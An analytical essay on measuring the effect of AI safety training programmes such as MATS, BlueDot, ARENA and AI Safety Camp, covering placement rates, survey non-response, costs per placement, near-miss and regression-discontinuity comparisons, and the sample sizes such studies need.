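In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, responded. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent.

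The survey also found that some 54 percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. If they were typical, about 35 percent of all respondents had taken a job this way, less than half of the 78 percent, which also includes interns and people working on their own.

Since joining MATS, 68 percent had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which 45 percent had written. A funder who assumes "published" means in a journal or at a conference will therefore overestimate the research record. When MATS asked whether the publication would have happened without the programme, 78 percent answered "possibly not" or "probably not". This figure is separate from the 78 percent who were in the field.

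Thirty percent would have attended without any stipend. If MATS could identify those people and not pay them, it would save an average of 0.3 × \$15,000 = \$4,500 per fellow on its 2026 terms. But applicants would have a strong incentive to say they needed the money. Eliminating the stipend for everyone would lose the other 70 percent and select people who can afford three months without pay.

### The people who did not answer

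Seventy-two alumni answered the survey, a response rate of 46 percent, so there were about 157 alumni in total and about 85 did not reply. About 56 of the respondents were in the field. Because the survey has no information on the alumni who did not reply, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 ÷ 157), if none of them were in the field, to 90 percent (141 ÷ 157), if all of them were.

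The general calculation is:

lowest possible rate = response rate × rate among respondents = 0.46 × 0.78 = 36 percent

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + (1 − response rate) = 0.36 + 0.54 = 90 percent

The gap between the two always equals the share of people who did not answer, so surveying ten times as many alumni at the same response rate would leave the same gap of 54 percentage points.

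Neither end of the range is likely. If people outside the field were less keen to reply, the alumni who didn't respond might be half as likely to work in it, at 39 percent. The overall rate would then be 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0.39 = 57 percent. That is a guess, but using 78 percent as the overall rate is also a guess, because it assumes that alumni who didn't respond were as likely to work in the field as those who did.

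Looking people up is better than guessing. If MATS found out what half of the missing 85 were doing, the range would shrink from 54 points to 27. At 20 minutes a person, this would take one employee about two working days. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* looked up 101 of the camp's participants to counter response bias.

### Later MATS figures

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed the 106 of 123 replies that it could match to application data from the fourth cohort onwards. In its table, the share of respondents at an AI safety organisation ranges from 83 to 100 percent, depending on the cohort. Across all cohorts, that is about 101 of the 106 people, or 95 percent. But MATS writes in the accompanying text that 50 to 80 percent or more work at an AI safety non-profit or company.

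The table also places about 86 of the 106 respondents, or 81 percent, at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Both totals can be right only if at least three-quarters of the respondents belong to both groups. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic might reasonably count in both, but it would be surprising if so many alumni did. A mistake in sorting the answers seems more likely. Until MATS explains the overlap, funders can't rely on either column as a placement rate.

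MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer this survey. It gives no response rate, but it counted 446 fellows over its first four years. If it could have surveyed roughly that many, about 28 percent replied.

Publication rates are comparable only between cohorts that have had equal time to publish. All six respondents from MATS cohort 5.0 had published something since the programme, compared with 40 percent of those from 8.0 and 33 percent from 8.1. The later groups had only just finished or were still involved with the programme, so a funder can infer little from these figures about whether MATS was getting worse.

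In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It didn't describe its sample or definition in the announcement. The figure is close to the 78 percent from 2024, but the similarity doesn't confirm it, because MATS may have counted differently each time.

The most detailed follow-up covers a smaller group, the 36 scholars who took MATS's four-month extension between April and July 2024. About five months later, MATS reached 18 of them. Of those, 11 (61 percent) were working full time on AI safety, 22 percent were doing some safety-related work, and 17 percent had not found employment. Because MATS didn't reach the other half, the share of all 36 working full time on safety could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent.

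In this follow-up, MATS compared what people had planned with what happened. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so, though one person took a technical role outside safety at such a company. A third of those who replied were doing independent research, and 22 percent were studying for a doctorate. For many of them, MATS had led to further training or grant-funded work. A funder would need to include the cost of that further work or training when calculating what it takes to get someone into a job through the fellowship.

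### Courses, bootcamps and doctorates

BlueDot Impact offered places on its 2022 course to 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. Staff later searched for everyone's public profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent a survey in January 2024, so that the count would not rely only on people who answered the survey. BlueDot concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time. It gives this as 37 percent, although 123 ÷ 342 is 36 percent.

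Excluding the 18 participants who were already in the field when they started the course, there were 105 more people in the field than before. Of those 105, 85 had said on their application that they wanted to work in AI safety, and 20 had expressed no such interest. These figures give some indication of whom the course attracted, but they don't show what these people would have done without it.

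The search relied on staff to judge whether someone's online presence showed work motivated by AI safety, and it could easily have missed a person in a government job with no public profile. BlueDot also had poor records of who attended in 2022. The 342 are people it offered places, and some may have attended very little. The rate among people who finished the course could therefore be higher or lower than 36 percent. Still, starting from everyone who got an offer is much better than counting only those who replied.

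BlueDot Impact now runs more courses at a much larger scale and advertises that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The 2022 figure of 36 percent counted AI safety work after about two years, so the two are not comparable, and the lower figure doesn't show that the courses have become less effective.

ARENA measures outcomes much earlier. On the last day of its sixth bootcamp, 3 October 2025, ARENA found that 4 of the 27 participants (15 percent) had confirmed offers of full-time technical AI safety work starting within four months, and 23 were applying or planning to apply. Some of the 4 may already have been in the field, because ARENA counted offers to continue such work as well as to begin it.

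Earlier cohorts had similar results. At the end of the fourth bootcamp, in autumn 2024, ARENA reported that 4 of 33 participants had full-time AI safety roles and 24 were applying or planning to apply. For the fifth, it counted 8 confirmed offers. These numbers are a starting point for a placement rate, but very few people can finish a five-week course and a hiring process at the same time, so a funder should ask ARENA where the other 23 people from the sixth cohort were a year later.

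ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026, prompted by an audit of 17 programmes. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's write-up of the audit, ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for non-respondents and a full cost per outcome. The team also chose its outcome measures before sending the alumni survey. This makes the assessment a good source on what bootcamps cost, though ML4Good has not yet compared participants with rejected applicants.

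Governance programmes often name the places their alumni go. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and it lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places alumni went that year. The list doesn't show how many people went to each place, so it can't replace a placement rate.

Outcomes for funded doctoral students are the hardest to assess. The Future of Life Institute says its former fellows have joined leading institutions and advanced important research, but gives no numbers. Its fellowships began in 2021, and a student who started a five-year doctorate that year would finish in 2026. A placement rate calculated before then would mostly have covered people who were still students. Funders could now begin to follow the earliest groups, including students who left without a degree.

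### What counts as working in AI safety

The placement rate for the 18 people in the MATS extension follow-up depends heavily on what counts as a placement. It is 6 percent, or one person, if only jobs at technical safety organisations count, 61 percent if any full-time AI safety work counts, and 83 percent if people who do some safety-related work are included. MATS also says about 17 percent found work at established organisations, a figure that may be based on another definition.

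Independent research is the hardest route to classify. An independent researcher with a year's grant, a clear project and regular contact with other researchers may be doing the same work as an employee, while another may be reading papers between job applications. In the 2024 alumni survey, no longer counting independent researchers lowers the share working on alignment from 78 to 49 percent. If the missing alumni are included as before, between 23 and 77 percent could be working or interning on alignment.

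Grants sometimes pay for the independent work. The 2024 extension scholars, for example, generally had to secure money from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. A funder that pays for a fellowship and then gives a fellow a research grant has paid for part of the outcome. It is reasonable to count that person as placed, but the cost should include the research grant.

Some programmes report a single percentage without defining which jobs it counts. In the same audit, Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a London research programme, claimed in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that the Talos Fellowship, for European AI policy, claimed 58 of 83, or 70 percent, in a donation appeal. Talos at least gives the numbers behind its percentage, but without definitions a funder can't tell whether LASR places a larger share of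 its people or counts more kinds of work.

A funder can avoid some of this by asking every applicant for the same figures. For example, it could ask how many of the people who started a programme were spending at least half their time on paid AI safety work 18 months later, with employees, doctoral students and independent researchers listed separately. Each funder could then decide which groups to include without asking programmes for new figures.

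### One person on several lists

Several programmes can list the same person, as with Marius Hobbhahn, so their combined total of placements can be too high even if each programme reports its placement rate accurately.

Chris Clay assembled what Thomas-Walters calls the largest alumni dataset in the field, covering 647 people from nine fellowships that people often take shortly before a job. Of these, 139 people (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, including some who did both. The 647 people had therefore taken at least 786 fellowships, so a funder who counted each fellowship place as a new person would overcount by at least 21.5 percent.

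About 20 percent of people from the ERA fellowship later did another fellowship, compared with 7 percent from MATS. A funder assessing ERA might therefore want to know how many people entered another fellowship as well as how many found jobs. A second fellowship can be worthwhile, since some people need six months of training where others need three, but the cost of placing them includes both programmes.

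Clay used the same data to estimate how many alumni were working in AI safety, and got a result similar to MATS's own. He extracted profiles partly with AI tools and judged by eye which jobs counted as AI safety work, without a formal definition. He described the results as a rough guide. The dataset also included current participants. The dataset is more useful for tracing people between programmes than for estimating how many remain in the field.

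BlueDot's £440 course and 36 percent placement rate give a cost of about £1,200 for each person who was later in the field. For MATS, \$98,000 per starting fellow and a placement rate between 36 and 90 percent give a cost between about \$109,000 and \$272,000. BlueDot's 123 people include any who went on to expensive fellowships, and the £1,200 excludes that later spending, so these figures don't show that the course is around a hundred times better.

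The route from BlueDot's course through ARENA and then MATS to a research job costs about \$109,000 per person (\$570 + \$10,400 + \$98,000, at \$1.30 to the pound). A funder can compare this total with the cost of another complete route to the same job. To judge BlueDot alone, the funder would need to know how much the course changed the person's chances of completing the later steps.

The table below lists the costs and placement rates. The rates cover different periods and use different definitions, and in most rows the placement rate comes from earlier cohorts than the cost. "Empty" marks a figure that a funder would have to get from the programme or its participants.

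| Route | Cost per participant | Placement rate | Sample, date and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral place, five years | \$250,000 in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 models; about \$309,000 with assumed extras | Empty | Empty |
| Fellowship: MATS | About \$54,000 for 12 weeks; \$98,000 to \$142,000 with the extension, partly assumed | 78% of respondents; 36–90% of all alumni | MATS: 72 people, 46% response, 2024; includes interns and independent researchers |
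| Fellowship: MATS extension | Empty for the 2024 group | 61% of respondents; 31–81% of all scholars | MATS: 18 of 36 people, about five months later; full-time AI safety work |
| Fellowship: GovAI | Empty | Empty | 74 fellows in 2025 |
| Bootcamp: ML4Good | About €1,500; €2,000 with assumed staff costs | Empty | Empty |
| Bootcamp: ARENA | Roughly £8,000, from one grant | 15% | ARENA: 27 people, last day of the 2025 bootcamp; confirmed offers, including offers to continue |
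| Online course: BlueDot | About £440 in 2022 | 36% | BlueDot Impact: 342 people offered places, traced by early 2024; roughly full-time AI safety work |
| Upskilling grant, six months | About \$33,000, partly assumed | Empty | Empty |

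## Estimating what would have happened without the programme

MATS's 78 percent and BlueDot's 36 percent both include people who would have ended up in AI safety anyway. To find out what a place adds, a funder has to subtract the share of the same participants who would have got there on their own:

cost per added person = cost per participant ÷ (placement rate − placement rate without the programme)

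Suppose a MATS place costs \$98,000 and 70 percent of fellows end up in the field. If 50 percent would have done so without MATS, each added person costs \$490,000. If only 10 percent would have, each costs about \$163,000. MATS could establish the 70 percent by tracing its alumni, but nobody can observe how many of them would have entered the field without the programme, because they all attended. An evaluator has to estimate that from the fellows' own accounts or from what happened to other people.

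### Asking people what influenced them

The cheapest method is to ask people what influenced their careers. In 2020 and 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. Asya, a member of its capacity-building team, says the team wanted to learn what its grants had achieved. In one question, Coefficient Giving asked respondents to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

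In 2023, 60 percent of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent named EAG or EAGx, the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Only 2 percent named MATS, but its first cohort had started only in the winter of 2021–22.

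These answers are decent evidence that deliberate efforts shape careers in the field. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were already in the field or close to it. For example, 82 respondents named a university group. That would be about 4 percent of the students reached if the groups had reached 2,000, but about 0.4 percent if they had reached 20,000 (both totals are hypothetical). The survey results would be the same in either case, because students who attended a group and then went into unrelated work weren't in the sample.

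People can also name a programme as an important influence even if they would have entered the field without it. One person whom Asya quotes calls a career grant and the GovAI fellowship very important to their career, but thinks they would probably have entered AI governance anyway, only later. If so, neither programme added a person to the field, although this person could fairly list both among their top four influences.

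It is more useful to ask alumni how likely they would be to work in the field today without the programme. If four alumni answer 90, 80, 50 and 0 percent, the programme added 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.8 people. These are still guesses, and grateful alumni may give the programme too much credit, as 80,000 Hours discovered when Ajeya Cotra questioned the people behind its largest plan changes. A programme can check the guesses by asking applicants what they will do if it turns them down, then finding out what the rejected ones did. If most of the rejected applicants planned to give up on AI safety but half are working in it two years later, the admitted applicants' guesses probably need a similar correction.

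### Judging each career from outside

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams under a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research to work out how many new researchers it produces. The resulting study, published in 2024, is the most careful case-by-case assessment of any AI safety programme. Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and had finished long enough ago for careers to develop.

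They first found 21 people who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or any follow-up to it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have moved into safety anyway. That left 8 people, or 7.9 percent, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

Arb Research also ran a survey, and 24 people replied, about a tenth of everyone who had attended any camp. Four of them (17 percent) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. The assessors gave more weight to the tracing and settled on 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

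The camp's proposed budget was \$60,000 to \$300,000 a year, for roughly 100 participants. Dividing each budget by 5 or 10 new researchers gives four possible costs:

| | 10 new researchers | 5 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| \$60,000 budget | \$6,000 each | \$12,000 each |
| \$300,000 budget | \$30,000 each | \$60,000 each |

Arb's summary gives a range of \$12,000 to \$30,000, the two middle figures. A funder who already knows which budget it is paying for shouldn't use that range, since the cost on the larger budget is \$30,000 to \$60,000.

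The range of 5 to 10 percent is also too narrow. With only 8 cases out of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent by chance alone, even if the assessors judged every case correctly. They may also have misjudged some cases. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, as the assessors acknowledge, so some of the 8 might have started publishing without it. The method could also undercount the camp's effect. It would have excluded an experienced machine-learning researcher at the second step, even one who switched to safety because of the camp, and it would have missed people who joined a policy team and published nothing.

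Arb compared the camp with upskilling grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged \$53,000 for a year of study. Even if every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp would cost about the same or less per new researcher. That assumption favours the grants, but the main uncertainty about the camp is still how many similar people start publishing on AI safety without one. If 4 in 100 do, the camp's effect is half as large as it appears.

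### Comparing attendees with people who stayed away

Fodor and Tidmarsh, two organisers of the September 2023 EAGxAustralia conference, tried to measure this kind of background change directly. They surveyed attendees in the weeks before the conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people on the Australian mailing list who had not attended. Their 2024 study is the closest thing to a controlled evaluation in this part of the non-profit sector, although the conference covered many causes besides AI.

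Their design is called difference in differences. It takes the change among attendees and subtracts the change among everyone else:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, though they can start at different levels. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant difference on 19 of 20 numerical measures, such as events attended, friends in the movement and job applications. They conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about 20 percent on most of them.

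Donations were the exception. Attendees' donations rose by 43 Australian dollars while the comparison group's fell by 1,263, so the formula gives an effect of 43 − (−1,263) = 1,306 dollars. But the survey asked about the previous six months, and many Australians donate in June, at the end of the tax year, so their gifts showed up in the first survey and not in the second. The comparison group contained some large annual donors, and without them the difference fell to 341 dollars, which could easily be chance. An AI safety programme would have the same problem if it compared students, who look for jobs in spring, with professionals, who look all year round.

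The groups differed in other ways from the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had applied for grants and jobs far more recently. The organisers suspect that more of the attendees were students, but they hadn't asked anyone's age. About 42 percent of each group dropped out before the second survey, leaving 78 people in total. The remaining attendees were only about 15 percent of those at the conference.

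The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. One reader calculated that it had about a 23 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on the scales for attitudes and behaviour, and that it would have needed around 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance. Other readers pointed out that someone who already volunteers, donates and attends everything has little room to score higher, but might still meet a future employer at the conference.

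This null result is consistent with the Coefficient Giving survey, in which 12 percent of respondents named these conferences as a top influence. If a conference redirects the career of one attendee in fifty, a sample of 38 attendees will probably include one such person or none, while a survey of people already in the field will include many.

### How a near-miss comparison works

Selective programmes have a better comparison group in their own files. A near-miss applicant, someone just below the admission line, wanted the same place at the same time and was almost good enough to get it. Regression discontinuity is the method of comparing people just above and just below such a line. It works like this:

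1. The programme scores its applicants and admits those above a certain score.
2. Before anyone looks at careers, the evaluator fixes the outcome and the date, such as full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision.
3. The evaluator picks a band on either side of the line and checks that applicants in the two halves had similar degrees, publications and safety experience when they applied.
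4. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up everybody's outcome, using the same sources and the same amount of effort for both groups.
5. The evaluator fits a trend through the outcomes on each side and measures the jump at the line.

Comparing average outcomes for admitted and rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect, because higher-scoring applicants tend to do better even without it. In an invented example, the programme admits applicants who score at least 70 out of 100. Among rejected applicants, the share later working in AI safety rises steadily from 30 percent at a score of 60 to 40 percent just below 70. Among those admitted, it rises steadily from 55 percent at 70 to 65 percent at 80. The two groups average 35 and 60 percent, a gap of 25 points. At the cutoff, though, the share jumps from 40 to 55 percent, so the programme's effect there is 15 points, and the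 other 10 points of the gap come from admitting stronger applicants.

In practice, some people turn down their offers, and some rejected applicants get in a few months later. If 90 percent of those just above the line attend the programme and 15 percent of those just below it eventually do too, crossing the line raises attendance by 75 percentage points. Dividing the 15-point jump in the outcome by 0.75 gives 20 points, the effect on people whose attendance depended on which side of the line they fell. Evaluators call this version of the method a fuzzy design.

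The method fails if staff move favoured applicants above the cutoff, because the people just above it are then no longer comparable to those just below. It also works badly if scores are unreliable. A reader with experience of technical hiring described a round that failed because the panellists disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final score hid this. A programme can test for this problem by comparing two assessors' scores for the same application.

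### What near-miss studies found in science

Science funders have used this method for years. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs, which the national funder awarded strictly in order of score. The study compared the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring rejected applicants.

Twenty-six percent of applicants who just won the first grant later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who just missed. The winners also collected about €180,000 more in research money over the following eight years, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the near-misses. The grant advanced people's careers, but Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff.

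Losing discouraged people from applying again, which is part of the explanation. Only 40 percent of the near-misses applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the winners, and the difference did not arise because near-misses had left academia or the country.

The effect looks smaller elsewhere. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports on the institute's replication, which used more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. Among all applicants, 26 percent of early winners won later funding, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Among those close to the funding line, 20 percent of winners and 18 percent of losers did, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants. An AI safety programme that compared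 its alumni with all its rejected applicants would probably exaggerate its effect in the same way.

RoRI also reports that near-misses who applied again had better citation records than winners who did. This is probably because rejected researchers tend to reapply only when their work is going well, not because rejection spurred them on. Similarly, an evaluator who traced only the near-misses still in AI safety would be looking at the most determined ones, and might mistakenly conclude that rejection was good for people.

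The closest evidence on money spent on training comes from *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007), which examined two decades of applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Winning either a postdoctoral fellowship or a standard research grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years. For the research grants, this was a gain of only about 7 percent, because unsuccessful applicants typically published 14 papers in that time. Many of them had probably found money elsewhere.

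Doctoral fellowships show similarly modest effects. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared winners of the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship with applicants who received an honourable mention but no money. It matched the two groups on background, which left 3,678 people from the 1995 to 2005 competitions. The fellowship raised the chance of finishing the doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of a first job in academic research by 4.3 points. It had no clear effect on getting a tenure-track post, though winners published more and received more citations.

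At the fellowship's 2021 value of \$138,000, a gain of 2.5 percentage points works out at about \$5.5 million for each extra doctorate (\$138,000 ÷ 0.025). That overstates the cost to society, because universities usually paid the other students through teaching or research jobs and so saved money on the winners. But the figure should concern a private funder whose students could get a stipend anyway. Such a fellowship would have to justify its cost mainly by changing what students work on or improving their work, and Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not measure whether students changed topic.

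*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young Russian medical researchers who won a grant with those who applied and failed, and found that winning led to no additional articles or citations. Combining the Russian data with similar studies from four other countries produced a small positive effect. The author attributes even this effect to promising young scientists maturing, as they would have done without a grant.

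### How far this carries over to AI safety

Most of these applicants already worked in research, so a grant could change their prospects but would rarely change their profession. Someone applying to an AI safety fellowship may be a software engineer who will go back to an ordinary job if rejected. The fellowship also provides a mentor and a project, whereas the Dutch grant provided money and prestige. Both differences suggest that AI safety programmes could have larger effects than science grants, though nobody has shown that they do.

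The Dutch result about rejection suggests that near-miss studies can also overstate a programme's benefit. Suppose that 45 percent of borderline applicants would enter the field if the fellowship didn't exist. Rejection discourages some of them, lowering the rate to 40 percent, while admission raises it to 55 percent. A near-miss study would report an effect of 15 percentage points, but only 10 of those are a benefit, and the other 5 reflect harm to the people the programme rejected. Programmes can reduce that harm with little effort by telling near-misses how close they came, as RoRI recommends to science funders.

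Other fellowships also complicate the comparison, because people who narrowly miss MATS often join one, just as rejected American scientists found other grants. If those fellowships raise the rate among near-misses from 40 to 48 percent, the measured effect of MATS shrinks from 15 points to 7. The 7-point figure is right for a donor deciding whether to expand MATS while the other fellowships continue, but too low for a donor who wants to know what fellowships contribute as a whole.

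### What the programmes have published

For her 2026 audit, Thomas-Walters looked for published evidence of this kind from 17 programmes. She is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs, the Anthropic fellowship and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American policy jobs. She used AI tools for the first search, then checked each figure against the programme's own pages.

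None of the 17 had published results for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or a randomised control group. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on what participants told them. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats next to their headline figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. ML4Good has since said it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

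The audit covered only what programmes publish, so some may know more than they have released. Most programmes are small and busy, and few employ anyone trained in evaluation. But according to Thomas-Walters, they all score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, which is nearly everything a near-miss study needs. Outcomes can often be found on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. At 20 minutes a person, tracing 400 people would take one employee less than four weeks and cost far less than a single MATS place.

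Privacy is a manageable obstacle. Applicants supplied their details for an admissions decision, so Thomas-Walters advises programmes to get fresh consent or document a legitimate reason for using them in research. A consent tick-box on future application forms would solve most of the problem. Kairos is already building a database of participants and job applicants who have agreed to share their information.

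### How many people a study needs

Most programmes are too small to produce a clear answer alone. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group who end up in AI safety and p₂ is the share of participants. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. If the programme raises the rate from 50 to 70 percent, then:

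n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 = 90

Planning for 100 people is sensible, since some will be impossible to trace. If the effect is 10 points rather than 20, the number needed roughly quadruples, to about 400.

A discontinuity design needs even more applicants, because those admitted also have higher scores, and the evaluator has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score. If scores are spread evenly across the band and the evaluator fits a straight trend, the design needs about four times as many.

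| True effect, from a base of 50% | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 | about 400 |
| 10 points | about 400 | about 1,600 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 | about 6,200 |

ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, and only some of them are close to the admission cutoff. Even MATS, with about 100 fellows in a cohort, would need several years of records to provide a large enough sample. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling applicants from several programmes. If a third of the 647 people in Chris Clay's alumni dataset were near the cutoff when they applied, and each could be compared with one applicant who narrowly missed it, each group would have about 215 people. A simple comparison could then detect an effect as small as about 13 percentage points, and a discontinuity design one as small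 as about 25.

Pooling programmes gives an average, which could hide one excellent fellowship and several useless ones. The evaluator would also have to match names across programmes, because the same person may have narrowly missed a place at MATS and been a fellow at ERA. The average would still be a big improvement for a funder with no comparison data.

A small study can also be useful if readers don't take "not significant" to mean "no effect". Suppose MATS traced 100 people on each side and found rates of 60 and 50 percent. The plausible range for the effect would run from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so MATS might add nobody, but a very large effect would be unlikely. At \$98,000 a place, an effect of 24 points would mean paying about \$400,000 per added person, so the funder could set aside any cost estimate much below that.

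Cheap courses are harder to test because they can be worth funding even when their effect is tiny. If BlueDot's £440 course raised its placement rate by one percentage point, each additional placement would cost £44,000. Detecting a rise from 36 to 37 percent would take about 36,000 people in each group, more than BlueDot has taught. A funder might instead measure an earlier, more common outcome, such as whether people apply to a fellowship within a year, and separately estimate how often such applications lead to jobs.

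### Objections from the programmes

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible. It doesn't try to admit only people who would otherwise not have found a job in the field, though he said its alumni include many of them. In the MATS alumni survey, 10 percent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that a near-miss study is well suited to measuring speed, since the date of someone's first job is easy to find. The evaluator would need to check at more than one date. If 60 percent of fellows and 45 percent of near-misses are in the field after 18 months, but 60 percent of both groups are there after three years, the programme got people into the field sooner but added no one in the long run.

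Kidd also explained that mentors choose their own fellows, so MATS staff don't rank applicants and take the top hundred. Mentors volunteer their time, and he thinks the best of them would leave if MATS assigned them people they hadn't picked. This is a good argument against experiments that assign fellows to mentors, but a retrospective study doesn't require any mentor to accept anyone. Because each mentor chooses separately, MATS has many admission cutoffs instead of one. An evaluator could ask which applicant each mentor would have taken next and compare that person with the last one the mentor accepted.

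He was more doubtful about waiting for results, because the outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. This delay is a problem for a new trial, but a study of old applications would avoid it because the applicants MATS turned down in 2023 and 2024 have already had that long.

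Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS but never released them. He suggested these might be better than an outside evaluation, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge safety research. Others replied that a grantmaker's job is to choose among the grants on offer, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Kidd later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest, but he thought it would be hard to staff. The unpublished investigations may well be good, but smaller donors can't use them or check whether they include a comparison group.

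Someone who has worked with ML4Good argued that a bootcamp may admit 15 people but run mainly for the best 3, who could matter more than the other 12 together. A near-miss study compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so it doesn't measure the programme's effect on those 3. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make less difference to them.

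Both could be true. Suppose a top applicant's career is worth 10 units and a borderline applicant's is worth 1. If the programme raises the top applicant's chance of entering the field by 5 points, from 90 to 95 percent, it adds 0.5 units. If it raises the borderline applicant's chance by 20 points, it adds 0.2. Most of the value then comes from the top applicant, even though the borderline applicant's chance rises four times as much. If the top applicant's chance rose by only 1 point, the programme would add just 0.1 units there, and most of the value would come from the borderline applicant. A near-miss study measures the effect on borderline applicants, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more places. It can't settle whether the programme should exist, because that also depends on the effect on top applicants.

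A randomised trial could measure both by drawing lots among everyone good enough to attend. It would need no assumptions about scores, but the strongest applicant might lose the draw. Several people in the discussion thought that would be unfair at a critical point in someone's career, and Kidd worried that weaker fellows would waste the time of scarce mentors. Some science funders use a milder version called partial randomisation, in which clearly strong applicants get grants as usual and only borderline ones enter a draw. If MATS set aside 20 places in each cohort for a draw among 40 borderline applicants whom its mentors would be happy to take, after five cohorts it could compare 100 applicants who got a place with 100 who didn't.

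## Judging the quality of research and of people

Suppose a lottery among borderline applicants showed that a fellowship adds 20 people to the field. One of them might start an organisation that tests AI models for governments, while another spends three years on an idea that doesn't work. To tell them apart, funders look at papers, citations, expert opinion, jobs and new organisations, all of which depend on more than quality.

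### Papers and citations

MATS advertises its research record each time it opens applications, so its totals are easy to track over time. The top row below comes from its call for summer 2026, and the others come from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* and *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. MATS gives its publication and citation counts as minimums.

| Call for applicants | Fellows so far | Publications | Citations | Citations per publication |
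|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 446 | 150 | 7,400 | 49 |
| Autumn 2026 | 527 | 200 | 12,300 | 62 |
| Winter 2027 | 631 | 215 | 17,000 | 79 |

Between the autumn and winter calls, MATS added about 15 publications and 4,700 citations. New papers rarely collect 300 citations each within months, so most of the added citations must have gone to older papers. A funder who saw only the last column might mistake an increase that came mostly from papers aging for an improvement in the research.

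Growing interest in the field also raises citations. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A safety paper now has a larger audience than an equally good one had a few years ago.

Fellows also publish unevenly, which the totals don't show. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts publications by cohort. Of the 42 people in cohort 6.0, 26 had published something after two years, and the median was one publication. In cohort 9.0, only 12 of 87 had published after about six months. In cohort 6.1, 31 of 33 had published. MATS lists people who stayed on under their latest cohort, so 6.1 is probably mostly fellows who took the extension. They had more time to write and may have been stronger researchers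 to begin with.

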